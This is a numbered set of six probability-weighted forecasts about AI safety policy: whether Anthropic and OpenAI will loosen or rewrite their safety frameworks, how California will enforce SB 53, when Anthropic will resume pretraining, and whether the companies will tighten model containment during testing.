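1. By the end of 2027, Anthropic or OpenAI will loosen its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research (70%). Anthropic redefined its threshold twice between April and July 2026, and its remaining duties to delay depend on it. Progress in research is also hard to measure, so a company can nearly always find a respectable reason to revise the definition. The best reason to doubt this prediction is that Dario Amodei has publicly asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic would look foolish if it loosened its own limit while asking governments to impose one.

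2. When OpenAI publishes the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that it announced in August, the new text will replace the automatic halt at the Critical level with a decision by management (60%). OpenAI's models have reached that level for hacking, so the rule is no longer hypothetical. However, the halt hardly constrained OpenAI's work on Astra. The company may keep a rule that costs so little, especially while California is suing it.

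3. No developer will formally use a competitor clause before 2028 (85%). OpenAI would have to announce it publicly, which it could avoid by amending the framework or by counting competitors' models as part of the baseline risk. The prediction will probably fail if somebody publishes an open-weight model that can help amateurs make biological weapons. OpenAI wrote its clause for that kind of situation, and would find it fairly easy to justify using it.

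4. California will not collect a penalty under SB 53 before 2028 for a company's failure to follow its own framework (80%). Companies can amend their frameworks or argue that the wording is ambiguous, and prosecutors have other laws with stronger remedies. But the attorney general already has OpenAI under investigation, and the California Department of Justice is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The suit's allegation about internal policies is also close to an SB 53 claim, so a settlement could include one. The law itself may get stronger. OpenAI asked the state in August to toughen it, after originally opposing it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

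5. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before Anthropic resumes pretraining, Anthropic will still resume by the end of February 2027 (85%). It gave January as the date, and waiting longer would then cost it more. METR's finding that its safeguards were weaker than the public evidence suggested is a good reason for it to wait. An ordinary technical problem could also cause a delay and make the prediction wrong without showing anything about Anthropic's caution.

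6. OpenAI and Anthropic will both publish stricter rules for containing models during tests before the Commission decides whether to fine either of them (75%). Better containment costs much less than halting development, and regulators on two continents are asking about it. OpenAI has already promised more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. The companies' lawyers may object, though, because every new rule in a binding framework is one the company can be punished for breaking. They could advise the companies to improve their testing and leave the text alone.
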